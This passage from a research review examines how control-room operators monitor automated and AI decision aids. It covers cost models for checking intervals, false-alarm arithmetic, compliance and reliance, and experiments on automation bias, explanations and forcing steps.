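If checking rarely finds anything, it may be right to check less. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling such behaviour complacent, because the word blames the operator. They wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", in a passage reproduced in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. Human involvement can also make results worse. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment under time pressure in which people working with an automated aid performed worse than the aid would have alone.

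To call an operator complacent, one therefore needs a standard for how much checking is enough. A simple cost calculation gives one. Let *c* be the cost of one check, *r* the number of faults per hour that the AI misses, *h* the cost of each hour that a missed fault goes unnoticed, and *T* the time between checks. A missed fault waits on average half an interval for the next check, so the total cost per hour is

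*c* / *T* + *r* *h* *T* / 2

This is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* / (*r* *h*))

Suppose a check costs 1 unit, the AI misses one fault in 500 hours, and each hour that a missed fault goes unnoticed costs 4,000 units. The best interval between checks is then half an hour. An operator who checks the tanks only every three hours incurs about three times the minimum cost and is complacent by this standard. But if the AI misses one fault in 18,000 hours, or about two years of continuous operation, three hours is the best interval. The operator behaves the same way in both cases, and nobody in the control room is likely to know which miss rate applies.

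By the same formula, if an improved AI misses only a quarter as many faults, the best interval between checks doubles from half an hour to an hour. Each missed fault then goes unnoticed for 30 minutes on average instead of 15, so the expected harm from missed faults falls by half. It would have fallen by three quarters if the operator had kept checking every half hour. An operator can therefore adjust sensibly to a better system and still be slower to notice its failures, which is broadly in line with a meta-analysis of experiments on the degree of automation.

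If the display instead puts the nitrogen supply reading next to the diagnosis, and each check then takes a quarter of the effort, the best interval between checks falls from 30 minutes to 15. The operator spends half as much effort per hour on checking, and missed faults go unnoticed for half as long. This is the best theoretical reason to expect that a simpler display can both reduce effort and help operators catch more mistakes, and it agrees with experiments in which explanations helped when they made checking easy. But a designer can also simplify by removing the evidence and leaving only the conclusion, which makes the suggestion quicker to read but harder to check.

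The calculation assumes that every check reveals the fault and that harm grows steadily with time. In the tank example, however, harm jumps when the low pressure trips the plant. If the trip comes 12 minutes after the fault begins, a half-hourly check will usually be too late, and operators can't realistically check often enough to replace a working alarm. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought an alarm was not enough and the plant needed a reliable automatic response.

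Whether operators seem complacent can depend on the cost model used to judge their monitoring. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the best checking strategy for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. In that model, the best strategy does not depend on the automation's reliability. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently overall but improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them worse. They may have been learning the task, but their average performance alone would have made them look complacent.

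### How many alerts are real

The case for fewer suggestions rests largely on false alarms, which are hard to avoid when faults are rare. Suppose a real fault begins in two of the 1,008 ten-minute windows in a week, and an AI issues at most one alert per window. A sensitive setting catches 95% of the faults and gives a false alert in 2% of the other 1,006 windows, while a strict setting catches 80% and gives a false alert in 0.2%.

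| Per week | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| False alerts | 20.1 | 2.0 |
| All alerts | about 22 | about 3.6 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9% | 44% |
| Faults missed | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With the sensitive setting, about ten out of eleven alerts are false, even though the false alarm rate is only 2%. There are about 500 quiet windows for every fault, so a 2% error rate in the quiet windows produces about ten false alerts for every fault.

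Twenty-two alerts a week is not a problem in itself, as it is far below the alarm target of about one every ten minutes. But a plant that ran fifty such detectors, one for each section, would get about a thousand false alerts a week, roughly the target for all alarms combined. These false alerts would probably also cluster in startups and other unusual periods, when operators are busiest.

Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The sensitive setting is right in 98% of windows and the strict one in 99.76%, but a detector that never issued an alert would be right in 99.8%. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that automation can do more harm than good when its reliability falls below about 70% to 75%. But when faults are this rare, accuracy well above 75% doesn't show that an anomaly detector is useful.

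The strict setting gives operators about 18 fewer false alerts a week but misses 0.3 more faults, so it avoids 60 false alerts for each additional fault missed. If a false alert takes five minutes to dismiss, that saves five hours of an operator's attention per additional missed fault. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the fault. If a conventional alarm will go off later with enough time to act, the operator loses only the early warning. If nothing else in the plant would detect the fault, saving five hours probably doesn't justify missing it.

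Raising the threshold does not make the detector any better at telling faults from normal operation. Signal detection theory, which separates a detector's sensitivity from the threshold its designer chooses, measures sensitivity as

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Both settings in the table have a *d′* of about 3.7, so they could be the same detector with its threshold in two places. A detector with a *d′* of 4.5 could catch 95% of faults at the strict setting's false alarm rate. About half of its alerts would be real, and it would miss only 0.1 faults a week. A vendor who reports 90% fewer false alerts could have made either change, and only a count of missed faults would distinguish them.

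### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines compliance as an operator's tendency to act when a detector issues an alert, and reliance as the tendency not to act while it is silent. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

In principle, compliance should depend on how often alerts are real, and reliance on how often silence means nothing is wrong. Moving from the sensitive to the strict setting should therefore make operators more willing to act on an alert, since 44% of alerts are now real, and slightly more wary of silence, since the AI misses four times as many faults.

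People do not fully separate the two. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge left its permitted range, which it did in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third had an aid that caught all 40 faults in 80 trials but raised 32 false alarms, and the fourth had an aid that raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

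The false alarms reduced compliance, as expected, and also reduced reliance. Even when the aid was silent and nothing was wrong, students in the false-alarm group tracked the target less accurately than those with the perfect aid, which suggests they were still watching the gauge. They were also worse at telling faults from normal readings than the group whose aid missed faults (a *d′* of 2.04 against 2.61). Misses seemed to affect only reliance. Students in that group acted on every correct alert, and when the aid missed a fault, they accepted its silence only 5% of the time.

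If false alarms make people watch the process for themselves, filtering them out may make people watch it less. With the strict setting, operators might then trust the absence of an alert more, although it would be less reliable. They would also no longer get the 18 false alerts a week that made them look at the trends, where they might have noticed something the AI had missed. Filtering would remove a distraction that everyone complained about, but it could also lead to a few omission errors that hardly anyone would notice.

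The experiment does not show that this happens in plants. More than half of the alerts in the false-alarm group were real, a higher share than even the strict setting would give. The students with the miss-prone aid knew what kind of mistake to expect, saw it constantly, and learned after every trial whether they had been right. An operator who works 42 hours a week with the strict setting would encounter a missed fault about once every ten weeks, and might never learn that the AI should have caught it. Silence would be right in 99.96% of windows, compared with 99.99% at the sensitive setting, a difference too small to notice from experience. Plant operators would therefore probably compensate for misses much less than the students did.

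The 2019 experiment with 96 people supports this. Participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, which at least show the operator where to look. A high workload made participants worse at detecting failures.

### When to show a suggestion

A designer has to weigh these effects against each other for each kind of suggestion. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013; first presented in 1995) addresses this problem for the flight engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines from NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston. If an engine seemed to fail during a critical burn, the engineers had to decide quickly whether to continue the burn or stop it. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, and stopping too early could force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean. The engineers' main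 screen was crowded with readings, and each one took time to review.

Vista, the system built for these engineers, calculated the probability of each fault, including sensor failures like those that misled the operator at Texas City. It displayed ranked lists of likely faults and recommended actions. It could also enlarge the readings for a troubled engine without moving any subsystem from its usual place on the screen.

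Horvitz and Barry decide what such a display should contain by comparing the best action given what the screen already shows with the best action if it also showed the new item. They calculate the expected benefit of each action using all the information available to the computer, and the difference is the value of showing the item. That value is zero if the item would not change the action. They then subtract the loss caused by the delay while the person reads the item. They also treat the person's decision as a chance event, because the computer cannot predict with certainty how someone will respond to a display.

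The same reasoning gives a simple rule for AI suggestions. The formula below illustrates this rule but does not come from Horvitz and Barry.

Net value = *p* *a* *G* − (1 − *p*) *b* *H* − *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the suggestion is right, *a* the chance that the operator accepts it if it is right, and *b* the chance that the operator accepts it if it is wrong. *G* is the gain from following right advice and *H* the harm from following wrong advice, both compared with what the operator would have done unaided. *C* is the loss from the interruption, including any time spent checking the suggestion. The system should show the suggestion if the net value is positive.

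Suppose an AI's diagnoses are right 90% of the time, and following right advice gains 10 units while following wrong advice loses 100. In one design, operators see the evidence and carry out the action by hand, while in the other they see one line and accept it with a click.

| | Evidence and manual action | One line and one click |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (*a*) | 90% | 98% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (*b*) | 30% | 90% |
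| Expected gain | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Expected harm | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Cost of interruption (*C*) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Net value | +3.6 | −0.7 |

The simpler, one-click design cuts the cost of interruption by two thirds and gets more of the good advice accepted. But operators also accept three times as many wrong suggestions, so the system should withhold a suggestion that would be worth showing under the other design, even though the AI is equally accurate in both columns. With these figures, the one-click design would be better only if operators accepted fewer than about 47% of wrong suggestions.

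The one-click design comes out ahead, 6.5 to 6.0, if wrong advice causes a loss of 20 units instead of 100, as it might for a setpoint whose effects the laboratory will check anyway. It also comes out ahead if the loss stays at 100 but the AI is right 99% of the time. But the AI must be that accurate during the kind of upset in which the operator will use the advice, when its accuracy may be far below the average over a quiet year.

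The rule also treats each suggestion in isolation. A suggestion that would not change today's action has no value under the rule, but it might have helped the operator keep track of the plant's state. The Energy Institute has the same worry about removing alarms. Each correct suggestion that an operator accepts with a click may also make them slightly more likely to accept the next wrong one, so *b* can rise over months without any change to the design. Vista avoided part of the first problem by letting engineers call up any information it did not display. A low score under the rule is a reason not to interrupt the operator, but a poor reason to make the information unavailable.

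## Laboratory experiments on failing automation and wrong advice

The value of a simpler display depends heavily on how often operators accept wrong suggestions, which plant records rarely contain. Researchers can measure this in a laboratory by making an aid fail at a chosen moment, randomly assigning people to different versions of it, and comparing them with people who have no aid. Because assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups can be attributed to the aid. However, the participants are usually students, who learn the task in a day or two and encounter a failure within hours.

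### Watching automation that sometimes fails

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Its 40 participants worked on a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

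After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Some of the first group had consistently poor automation, so steadiness itself seems to make people check less. An AI adviser in a plant will probably seem steady to its operators, even if its accuracy drops when the plant is in an unusual state.

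Participants in the flight simulation detected failures very well at every level of reliability when they had no other tasks. But having few other duties may not protect operators from over-reliance. The medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues had only one task, and they still missed most of the errors that the alerts failed to flag. Interruptions and longer lists of medicines made no measurable difference. The effort of checking may explain the contrast. Participants in the flight simulation only had to keep watching a display, while the medical students had to open a drug reference and read it.

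Eye tracking measures attention more directly than counting missed failures does. Merritt and colleagues cite studies in which people who missed automation failures had looked less often at the automated part of the screen.

### Measuring checks against a norm

To judge whether people check too little, researchers need a standard for how much checking is enough. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin developed one for AutoCAMS, a small process control task.

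AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a space capsule, which automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range. Nine faults can occur, including a blocked valve, a leaking valve and a defective sensor. When one occurs, a master alarm light turns red and an aid displays the cause. The participant then sends an order to repair that fault. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the order was for the wrong fault, the light stays red. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

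Tank levels, flows and trend graphs stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and then appear for ten seconds, so the computer can log every reading the participant checks before sending the repair order. This makes checking measurable but somewhat artificial, because control room screens show many readings permanently and operators can read them without clicking.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, worked out what a participant must do to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. The simplest faults require two readings, and faults of medium difficulty require three or four. The hardest require two readings and two trial interventions in the system, because two different faults would otherwise look the same. The measure of checking is

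verification = necessary steps taken before the repair order / all necessary steps

A participant who opens three of four necessary readings scores 75%. Some further readings are useful, but participants can confirm the diagnosis without them.

In the first of two experiments, 56 engineering students trained on one day and took the test on another. The test had five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. One group of 14 never had an aid. The other three groups had an aid only in blocks two to four. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then, at the end of the fourth block, named a wrong cause for an extra fault.

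While the aid was right, participants took 93.5% of the necessary steps, and this share did not fall over the two hours. They did open fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary. Manzey and colleagues consider this an efficient adjustment, and in AutoCAMS it was, because the students had learned all nine possible faults. But a plant can have faults that nobody has planned for, and a reading that is not needed to confirm the AI's diagnosis may point to one of them.

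### Following a wrong diagnosis

Despite this careful checking, 18 of the 42 students with an aid (43%) sent the repair order for the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. The experimenters had told everyone with an aid that it was not perfect and had explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis.

The share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis varied widely between experiments on nearly the same task. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that 74% of 23 students did so. The figure was 21% in an earlier AutoCAMS study that Manzey and colleagues cite, and 20% in Manzey and colleagues' own second experiment, among students who had not seen the aid fail before. Small groups probably account for some of the spread. In every case at least a fifth of trained and warned participants accepted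 the wrong advice, but none of these figures can be taken as a general rate.

Incomplete checking explains many of these errors. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, while those who followed it had opened 49%. About four fifths of those who followed it had not checked it fully, but the rest had opened every reading they needed and still accepted it.

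### Looking without seeing

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Eleven of them had opened all the necessary readings, which clearly contradicted the diagnosis.

The logs show that students who caught the mistake spent more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed that something did not fit. Students who missed it spent no longer than usual. They seem to have checked the readings without taking them in.

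The second experiment, with 88 engineering students, tested this explanation. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings showed. Of the 11 students who followed the diagnosis, six had skipped necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the diagnosis were right, but it was much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but could not give a clear reason for accepting it. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall every necessary reading they had checked.

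Four people are little evidence, and their memories could be wrong. A student who noticed the low flow and then accepted the diagnosis might have remembered a flow that fitted the decision. The timing data from the first experiment make this less likely, since a student who noticed the contradiction should have slowed down. Manzey and colleagues also cite a flight simulator study in which pilots looked at the autopilot's mode indicator and still got the mode wrong.

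In a plant, a log showing that an operator opened the right display therefore does not prove that the operator checked the suggestion. Putting the evidence next to the diagnosis also has limited benefit, because an operator who has seen the two agree a hundred times may stop reading the evidence. Operators would probably come to tick an "evidence checked" box out of habit too. Experiments have tested forcing steps, which are meant to make people think about the evidence before they accept advice.

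### What people learn from failures

Experiencing failures might work better than being warned about them. Bahner and colleagues told all their student participants that the aid could fail. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for about half of the students, and the experimenter made sure they learned of this. For the others, it detected all ten. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the 10th and 13th faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the final fault, the 14th.

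| | Experienced missed faults in training | Only told that failures could occur |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault in time | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault in time | 18% | 22% |

The students who had experienced misses in training watched the system more closely while the aid was silent, and far more of them noticed the first fault that the aid missed. By the second, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. The other students appear to have learned about as much from one miss during the test as they would have from the training, but operators in a plant would have to learn it from a real fault.

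The training did not help with wrong diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and about the same share of each group followed the wrong one. An earlier study by the same research group, which Bahner and colleagues describe, found the reverse. Students who had received wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely between alarms. People seem to learn which kind of mistake an aid makes rather than becoming more wary of it in general. This agrees with the distinction between compliance and reliance, and with the finding by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley that an aid's misses reduced only reliance. Operators would therefore need to experience both missed faults and wrong diagnoses in training.

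In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues showed half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start. They then varied how many correct diagnoses came before the wrong one at the end.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier wrong diagnosis | Earlier wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed it | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 followed it | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of the students who had not experienced an early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with under 5% of those who had. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure also took 97% of the necessary checking steps, against 92% for the others, and kept this up for two hours. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They did not check less as their trust recovered, which a plant could not have detected with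 a trust questionnaire alone.

As the table shows, more students followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones than after 20, although the difference was not statistically significant. The result therefore gives no evidence that a longer run of good advice makes people more careless. But 20 diagnoses is still a short run, which a plant section with two faults a week would reach in ten weeks. Manzey and colleagues point out that effects like carelessness usually develop over months and years in real work, and that it is hard to judge how compressing them into a few hours changes their strength.

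For the same reason, it is unclear how long a failure in training would keep an operator alert. The students were tested within hours of the failure, and an early failure may also have led them to expect another, since people know that experimenters plan failures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The AutoCAMS results support this for instructions, but they give some reason to hope that experiencing failures can at least reduce the bias.

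### How much the aid does

Manzey and colleagues also used their first experiment to compare three increasingly automated aids. The first only gave a diagnosis. The second added a list of actions, which the student carried out by hand. The third carried out the actions itself once the student had confirmed them.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and list of actions | Aid acts after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
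| Time from alarm to correct repair order | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time oxygen was out of range during faults | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

All three aids raised the share of correct diagnoses to nearly 100%, compared with 91% in the group without an aid. The most automated aid was clearly the best of the three for ordinary operation. Students who used it reported the largest fall in workload and immediately got better at recording the carbon dioxide level on time.

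It gave the same diagnoses as the other aids, however, so the more than seven seconds students saved came from accepting them sooner. Students also skipped more of the necessary steps for the hardest faults. They still opened the readings but tended to skip the trial interventions, perhaps because they were no longer used to operating the system by hand. Here a change that lowered effort did reduce checking, mainly where checking took the most work.

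The students with this aid did not follow the wrong diagnosis more often. But five errors in a group of 14 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 13% to 65%, so the experiment could easily have missed a large difference. Manzey and colleagues cite two experiments that did find one. In the first, pilots in simulated icing had an aid that identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, or an aid that also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than without an aid, especially if the aid recommended a response. The second experiment, on military command decisions, produced a similar pattern.

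In an earlier AutoCAMS experiment, by contrast, participants with the most highly automated aid spent more time checking its diagnoses. But that aid acted after a fixed interval unless the participant vetoed it, so accepting early saved no time. In the 2012 experiment, the aid acted as soon as the student confirmed. Manzey and colleagues mention this difference in time pressure as one reason the earlier result is hard to interpret. A fixed wait may encourage checking because hurrying saves no time.

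The last block, in which everyone worked by hand again, tested Bainbridge's claim that skills fade without use. Since the first block, students whose aid had left the actions to them had become better at keeping oxygen within range, while those whose aid had acted for them had become slightly worse. The effect was weak, but it appeared after only two hours with the aid. Students in all three groups could still diagnose faults as well as before, a better result than Bainbridge's argument would suggest, but they had kept checking most of the aid's diagnoses.

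A meta-analysis published in 2014 by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 studies of this kind. Each study had varied the degree of automation and measured performance on the automated task. It also had to include performance when the automation unexpectedly failed, situation awareness before the failure, or both. Some studies provided workload ratings as well. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise the results:

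| With a higher degree of automation | Result |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | Better |
| Workload | Lower |
| Performance when the automation fails | Worse |
| Situation awareness | Worse |

The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Their finding is the broadest evidence that less effort and poorer handling of failures tend to go together. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that few of the studies involved real operators in complex settings, and researchers disagree about whether the trade-off holds for professionals.

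The meta-analysis is also only indirect evidence about simplified suggestions. The studies varied how much work the machine did, whereas cutting a diagnosis from a page to a line leaves the machine's share of the work unchanged. The results are a reason for caution when a plant moves from diagnoses to recommended actions, or from manual execution to a single click, but they don't show that shorter wording has the same drawbacks.

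### How reliable an aid has to be

According to Wickens and Dixon (2007), an aid can be worse than none if it is less than about 70% to 75% reliable. Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments with aids above and below this threshold. In each, 36 students had to decide quickly whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. A cartoon figure above the shape suggested an answer. One figure was right 82% of the time and another 50%, and in some trials there was no figure.

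An aid that is right half the time in a choice between two answers provides no information. It made the students slower than they were without an aid, but not significantly less accurate. The better aid did not help with easy shapes. With difficult ones, it improved accuracy by about one percentage point in the first experiment, which could be due to chance. The improvement was clearer in the second experiment.

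In the first experiment, students used each aid in a separate session. They were less accurate when the 82% aid was wrong than when it was right, but wrong suggestions from the 50% aid made no significant difference, apparently because students had learned to ignore it. In the second experiment, the aids appeared in random order, and students adjusted less well to the reliability of each. Wrong suggestions on difficult shapes reduced accuracy whichever aid they came from. A plant that shows suggestions from several AI models on one screen could have the same problem, since operators may not keep track of which model to trust more.

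These experiments probably understate over-reliance. Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 students in the first experiment for answering correctly less than half the time when the 82% aid gave wrong suggestions on difficult shapes. The researchers took this as a sign that the students were not engaged in the task, but people who follow an aid without checking would score just as poorly.

No single threshold can apply to every aid, because the break-even point depends on the people using it. A rough calculation shows how. Let *u* be the share of faults that operators diagnose correctly without help, and *b* the share of wrong suggestions they accept. Suppose that they accept every right suggestion, and find the true cause whenever they reject a wrong one. With an aid of reliability *r*, they are then wrong in a share (1 − *r*) *b* of cases, compared with 1 − *u* without it. The two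 are equal when

*r* = 1 − (1 − *u*) / *b*

In the first AutoCAMS experiment, participants diagnosed 91% of faults correctly without the aid (*u*) and accepted 43% of its wrong suggestions (*b*). The aid would therefore have to be right about 79% of the time to match their unaided accuracy, which is not far from the threshold in the literature. If people accept only 20% of wrong suggestions, this break-even reliability falls to 55%. If they accept fewer than 9%, as the students with an early failure did, even a poor aid would not make their diagnoses less accurate, although it would waste their time.

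The calculation leaves out speed and the severity of different mistakes, and *b* would probably fall if an aid were often wrong. In the earlier example, a one-click design raised the acceptance of wrong suggestions from 30% to 90%. By this calculation, if operators are right 91% of the time unaided, that design would raise the reliability the AI needs to improve on their own diagnoses from 70% to 90%.

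## Experiments on timing, explanations and forcing steps

The AutoCAMS experiments varied how much work the aid did and what people knew about its failures. Other researchers have kept the advice the same and changed only how the screen presents it, usually to improve appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such experiments. The changes helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six, so a designer can't count on a display working just because it looks sensible.

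The accuracy of people's final answers can be misleading. If an AI is right more often than the people it advises, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their accuracy, even if they catch fewer of its mistakes. Researchers therefore have to measure how people respond to right and wrong advice separately.

### Explanations

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes early experiments in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's advice, both right and wrong, in tasks where people and the AI were about equally good. On the questions the AI got wrong, people did worse than they would have without the AI. In principle, an explanation lets people see when the AI's reasoning is faulty, but Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking these explanations was too much work. To check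 an AI's answer to a question about a text, for example, people have to read the text, which is most of the work of answering the question themselves.

They tested this idea online in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

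The highlighting made people less likely to accept a wrong exit in the largest mazes, where finding the way unaided took the most effort, but made no difference in small and medium ones. Explanations reduced this over-reliance more when they were easier to check. A line on the maze, for example, takes less effort to check than a route written out in words ("left, up, right"). Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

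These experiments are good evidence that a display can reduce effort and still help people catch mistakes, as long as it makes checking easier. Diagnosing a plant fault is like solving the largest maze, because finding the cause among thousands of readings is slow, but confirming a suggested cause may take only two or three. However, the highlighted route in the maze always showed exactly where the AI had gone wrong, whereas a language model can write a fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis with no obvious sign of the error.

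A later study with such a model found no improvement in how often people caught its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying used cars whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. An AI based on GPT-5.1 gave its verdict on each and was right 75% of the time. Adding a short written explanation raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they followed also rose, from 60.0% to 62.3%, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

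Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car. The same could happen in a control room. "This pattern resembles earlier controller failures" gives the operator a reason to believe the AI, but a reading such as "Nitrogen supply pressure: 0 bar" would help the operator check the diagnosis.

Designers can also explain an aid in advance, so that the explanation takes no time when a decision is due. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 psychology students steer a simulated ship away from collisions. An aid recommended a course 16 seconds into each scenario, and the students then had eight seconds to act. In the 32 scenarios that required a turn, the aid was right 28 times. The instructions explained that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the traffic rules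 for ships.

The students followed 72% of the right advice to turn and 68% of the wrong advice. In an earlier study, with an aid that did not consider the traffic rules, the figures were 66% and 85%. Both changes are improvements, but the two studies used different students and different versions of the aid, so the explanation may not have caused them.

Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which greater transparency made people working with automation faster and more accurate, but also made them depend on it more. This result is more encouraging than those of most of the experiments on explanations. One reason may be that transparency in such studies can include showing the raw data behind the advice, which people can check against the actual situation.

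*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) studied three experienced press-line operators from a car manufacturer. They made maintenance decisions on a simulated control panel in four fault scenarios based on data from a hydraulic press. One display gave only warnings and error codes. The other added causes, confidence cues and recommended actions. Apak reports that operators worked harder to interpret the bare warnings, and that they had steadier trust and better situation awareness with the second display.

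The study had three participants, no statistical tests and no published measurements, so its finding is closer to an impression than a result. The display with explanations also recommended actions, so it did more of the operators' work as well as giving them more information. Apak describes no trials with wrong advice. The study therefore gives some reason to think that operators find explained warnings easier to use, but no evidence that the explanations help them catch more mistakes.

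### Forcing steps

If people don't examine an explanation on their own, the interface can try to make them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed this idea from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs, and applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. In an online experiment, they showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

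Some participants saw the advice at once. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then revise it. The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
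| Got the whole replacement right | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The forcing steps recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. They clearly reduced over-reliance on the advice when people chose the ingredient. For the whole replacement, the share of people who followed the wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. None of the three steps worked significantly better than the others.

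Overall, people chose the right ingredient about as often with a forcing step (57%) as without one (56%), so the gain on wrong advice must have come with a loss on right advice. A rough calculation from the averages gives a loss of about five percentage points, from 72% to 67%, against a gain of 19 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. If an AI were right 95% of the time and the same shifts applied, a forcing step would be worthwhile only if failing to catch a wrong suggestion did at least five times as much harm as missing out on a right one. That may well be true of a diagnosis during an upset, but probably not of a setpoint that saves a little steam.

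Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but no more mentally demanding. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences were not statistically significant. The experiment is known for showing a trade-off between effectiveness and satisfaction, but the main evidence for it is a correlation in which people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A plant that chose a display based on operators' preferences could therefore end up with one that helps them catch fewer mistakes.

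Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit varied with need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of whole replacements that high scorers got right from 2% to 11%. For low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

Later results have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

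Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps with longer AI output. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from a language model, and planted an error in three of the plans. One group had to choose a step of the plan and identify the assumptions in it. Another had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a "Proceed" button.

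People missed the planted errors least often after the question about assumptions and most often after the what-if question. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant; neither differed significantly from the "Proceed" button group. A further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked the assumptions question to less accurate feedback than no question. The study doesn't show that either question is better than none, but it suggests that the choice of question matters and that users may choose badly, since participants found the what-if question more helpful. The groups reported similar workloads in sessions of about an hour.

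In a control room, an assumptions question would at least point the operator to the right kind of check. The diagnosis "Tank pressure controller has probably failed" assumes that nitrogen is available, so an operator who has to identify that assumption has a reason to look at the supply gauge. The what-if question would direct the operator to the consequences of a failure, which could help with planning but would not reveal that the diagnosis is wrong.

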